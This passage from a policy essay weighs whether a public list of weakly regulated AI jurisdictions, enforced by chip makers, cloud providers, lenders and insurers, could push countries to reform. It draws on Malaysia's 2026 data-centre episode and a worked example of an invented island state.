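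Providers still have limited legal duties. A 2023 US order would have made them report foreign customers who trained very capable models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The November 2026 rule gives data centres a reason to find out whether a customer has a Chinese parent company. Neither measure would punish a provider for serving a customer from a country with weak AI oversight.

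A cloud provider also has more to lose by leaving a listed country than a bank does by closing one foreign account, because it can't move a data centre that may have cost $2 billion. It has the most influence over the government before it builds, when it can still choose a neighbouring country. Once the data centre is built, the company has a reason to lobby against the listing.

### Lenders, investors and insurers

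Malaysia's experience in November 2026 is the best evidence that private lenders and investors would react. The country has attracted many data centres, and American and Singaporean authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. On 13 November, three days before the US rule came out, bankers said lenders had suspended about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). YTL Power, whose group had rented space to Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, had lost an eighth of its market value that week. One banker told Teoh that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you".

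The government moved nearly as fast. Two days after the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply with it, AsiaOne reported in *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). When the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on a trade blacklist, Malaysia had its investment agency tell data centres not to serve any of them, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Malaysia had a lot to protect, since data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026.

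The lenders feared that a data centre would never receive its chips and so couldn't repay its loan; they weren't reacting to a grade. The Megaspeed scandal broke at the same time, and the estimate that half the deals had stopped comes from unnamed bankers. By late November, one property consultant told Mustaffa that capital had become "more selective" but had not fled. The episode suggests that lenders would enforce an AI list if a listing threatened a country's chip supply, and perhaps not otherwise.

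Being named seems to have had some effect of its own on Singapore. Its government responded to the US rule by saying "We take our international reputation seriously" (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). It also opened talks with American officials about the licences (Stan 2026, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*). Sharman would expect this response from a place that depends on investors' trust.

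Malaysia's cooperation had limits because it also depends on China. A listed country with two powerful customers will probably try to keep both. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that on 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept American conditions on where American companies export chips they make in Malaysia, but would not impose similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere.

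Insurers are the least promising gatekeepers. They already use a country list in shipping, where a committee of London underwriters names dangerous waters and shipowners may have to pay extra to enter them. Owners pay because ports and lenders require insurance. No comparable rule makes AI developers insure against the harm their models cause, so a developer that lost its cover could carry on. A government could change that by requiring insurance for large training runs.

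### Getting off the list

How quickly a listed country recovered would depend on what the gatekeepers had withheld. Anthropic restored Fable 5 as soon as the US government allowed it. A lender can revive a suspended loan within weeks. But if a company has built its data centre in Thailand because Malaysia was under suspicion, Malaysia won't get that investment back by improving its laws.

The November rule lacks an action plan. Its summary explains how the Secretary of Commerce can add a country, but not what the five named countries must do to be removed. Malaysia could also comply fully and still lose business, because President Trump announced in November that he wanted to restrict American companies from building data centres abroad. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm cited in Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026), estimates that the restrictions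 could affect about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity, although the details aren't final. An AI body would have to persuade the United States not to let other disputes affect how it treats countries that have completed their action plans.

### What a listed country could still get

Open-weight models are the largest leak. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, became public on 4 November 2026. A month later, it led all open-weight models on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a country that lost access to closed models would fall behind by those months but could still use AI. It would still need enough chips to run an open-weight model for all its users.

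Such a model can also be dangerous. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor scored 33%. Anyone who has downloaded the model can keep using it whatever happens to their country. Finance has no real equivalent, because a launderer can spend a dollar only once, while a model can be copied without limit at almost no cost.

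A data centre in a listed country could keep using its existing chips every day for years after a cutoff. Dollar reserves also let a government pay for imports for a while after foreign banks withdraw, but it can spend each dollar only once. Engineers have proposed chips that would count their own calculations and stop at a limit, but these would not restrict the chips already installed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that the new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

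Old chips fall behind because the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a cluster large enough for a frontier model today would have about a sixteenth of the necessary compute in two years. This matters commercially but is less reassuring for safety, because a cluster that can train a model that helps people make a weapon in 2026 can still train one in 2028. Better methods will probably let it do so with less compute.

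Chinese chips are a smaller leak for now. According to TechNode, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's newest chips were already handling substantial traffic for one of its models. But Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, as the research group Epoch AI noted in November, and Chinese companies want most of them. The nearest equivalent in finance is China's system for international yuan payments, which helps a country buy Chinese goods but doesn't give it dollars. Both leaks will grow if China can supply more of what the United States withholds.

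A rich government might instead pay for a national model, which would protect the country much better from losing access to foreign models than from losing access to chips. The United Arab Emirates did this with Falcon, but its developers trained the 180-billion-parameter version, released in 2023, on chips rented from Amazon. Europe's public supercomputers have about 57,000 AI chips between them, according to Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, while Anthropic alone was due to get about a million from Amazon. Similarly, a state bank can lend as much of its own currency as it likes, but it can't create the dollars that a factory needs to buy foreign machines.

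### A small state goes through a listing

Orsana is an invented island state that earns $60 million a quarter from foreign companies' data centres. It has no law on training large models, and an AI body puts it on a public list. Meeting the body's standard would cost Orsana $80 million, mostly from paying for a regulator and losing customers who dislike the new rules. If the gatekeepers are strong, chip makers need a licence to sell to Orsana, and cloud providers risk fines for unchecked large training runs there. If the gatekeepers are weak, the listing has no legal consequences.

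| Quarter | Strong gatekeepers | Loss ($m) | Weak gatekeepers | Loss ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lenders suspend loans for a planned site | 3 | One lender asks for a legal opinion | 1 |
| 2 | A cloud company stops sending new customers; the government agrees to reform | 12 | Another lender charges slightly more | 1 |
| 3 | Two large customers move to a neighbouring country | 20 | Business returns to normal | 0 |
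| 4 | Parliament passes a licensing law | 20 | A developer who dislikes the tests at home rents spare chips | −2 |
| 5 | The regulator reviews its first training runs | 20 | The developer rents more | −4 |
| 6 | Assessors visit, and the body removes Orsana from the list | 15 | The developer stays | −4 |
| 7 | One large customer returns | 8 | The developer stays | −4 |
| 8 | The other stays away | 8 | The developer stays | −4 |
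| Total | | 106 | | −16 |

If gatekeepers are weak, Orsana gains $16 million because being listed advertises its lack of rules. It then has no reason to reform unless its ministers mind the embarrassment.

With strong gatekeepers, Orsana reforms, but the decision is closer than it looks in the table. Over two years, its losses and the $80 million for reform total $186 million, compared with $135 million if it had refused and kept losing $20 million a quarter. After that, reform saves Orsana $12 million a quarter, so it comes out ahead only in the thirteenth quarter. A government facing an election in two years might well refuse. If both large customers had returned as soon as Orsana left the list, reform would have paid off in the tenth quarter.

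A rival supplier could change the result. Suppose Chinese chips cut Orsana's loss from staying on the list to $8 million a quarter. Orsana loses that much even after removal, because one of its customers has left permanently, so it would gain nothing financially from reform.

Strong gatekeepers also can't do much about the chips already on the island. A local developer could use 3,000 of them in the third quarter to train a dangerous model and publish its weights before parliament passed the law. The body might then keep Orsana on the list for longer, but it couldn't withdraw the published weights.

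### The United States and China

American developers make the most capable public models and Chinese developers make the best open-weight ones, but a list could put little pressure on either government. The FATF has never listed the United States, and in AI the United States would also control most of the companies that could cut off a listed country. Nvidia would not stop selling chips to its American customers because foreign assessors rated the United States poorly. If the United States joined the body, it would be the list's main enforcer, even though it might deserve to be listed itself.

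A few other countries could withhold something the United States needs. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make those chips. But the Netherlands and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence, and cutting off American chip companies would ruin some of ASML's and TSMC's best customers. The EU can more realistically keep individual models out of its market, which doesn't require a country list.

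China already faces American controls on chips, so an AI listing would add little unless other countries joined in. Like Iran in the FATF's case, China has already lost much of what a listing would threaten, but it is far better able to make its own replacements because it has domestic developers, cloud companies and chip makers.

A list of weakly regulated jurisdictions would therefore do nothing about a dangerous model that an American company was using only internally. Supporters can reply that the list is meant instead to close off countries where developers might go to escape strict rules at home.

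### Whether developers move to lax countries

Heim and colleagues also warn of such an escape if only some countries supervise compute. Chinese companies provide the best evidence that it is possible. American controls have kept them from importing the most advanced chips since 2022, and many have rented the chips in Southeast Asia instead. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes Chinese companies training their models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, relays a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm ran Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

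Malaysia's rules helped. Teoh reports that the country doesn't require a licence to import AI chips or make data centres disclose who uses them. But the Chinese companies were looking for chips, not trying to avoid safety tests, and they kept their headquarters and most of their staff at home. A developer can move a training run by signing a contract with a foreign data centre, which is much easier than moving the company.

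Whole companies have moved less often. Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, apparently to get better access to foreign investors and technology. No frontier developer is known to have left its home country to avoid AI safety rules. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Leicht concluded in March 2026 that Europe couldn't attract the company. Anthropic needed American data centres and investors, and the US government could have cut off its chips and its remote access to American compute if it had tried to leave. Leicht was writing about a move to countries with stricter rules, but the same obstacles would stop a developer from moving to Orsana.

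Developers have more often responded to strict rules by keeping a product out of the market. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next models that handle images as well as text in the EU, because it found regulation there too unpredictable. This kind of decision puts pressure on the strict government but doesn't bring business to a lax one.

The Gulf states are a more plausible destination because they have cheap energy and state money. Those are enough to explain why OpenAI announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi with the local company G42 in May 2025, though the project still needed American permission for its chips. As of July 2026, the UAE's national government had no binding rules on general-purpose models, so any training done there would get little local oversight, whatever the reason for the move.

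The lack of developers fleeing safety rules is weak evidence that they would stay under stricter ones, because they have had little reason to leave. The United States has no federal licensing law, and the EU's rules apply to any model sold there, wherever the developer trained it. A better test would be a major AI country refusing permission for large training runs. Malaysia's recent growth suggests that compute could then move quickly. Approved spending on data centres there rose from RM1.25 billion in 2021 to RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026. If a body planned to publish its first list around 2031, the data centres could already be full by then.
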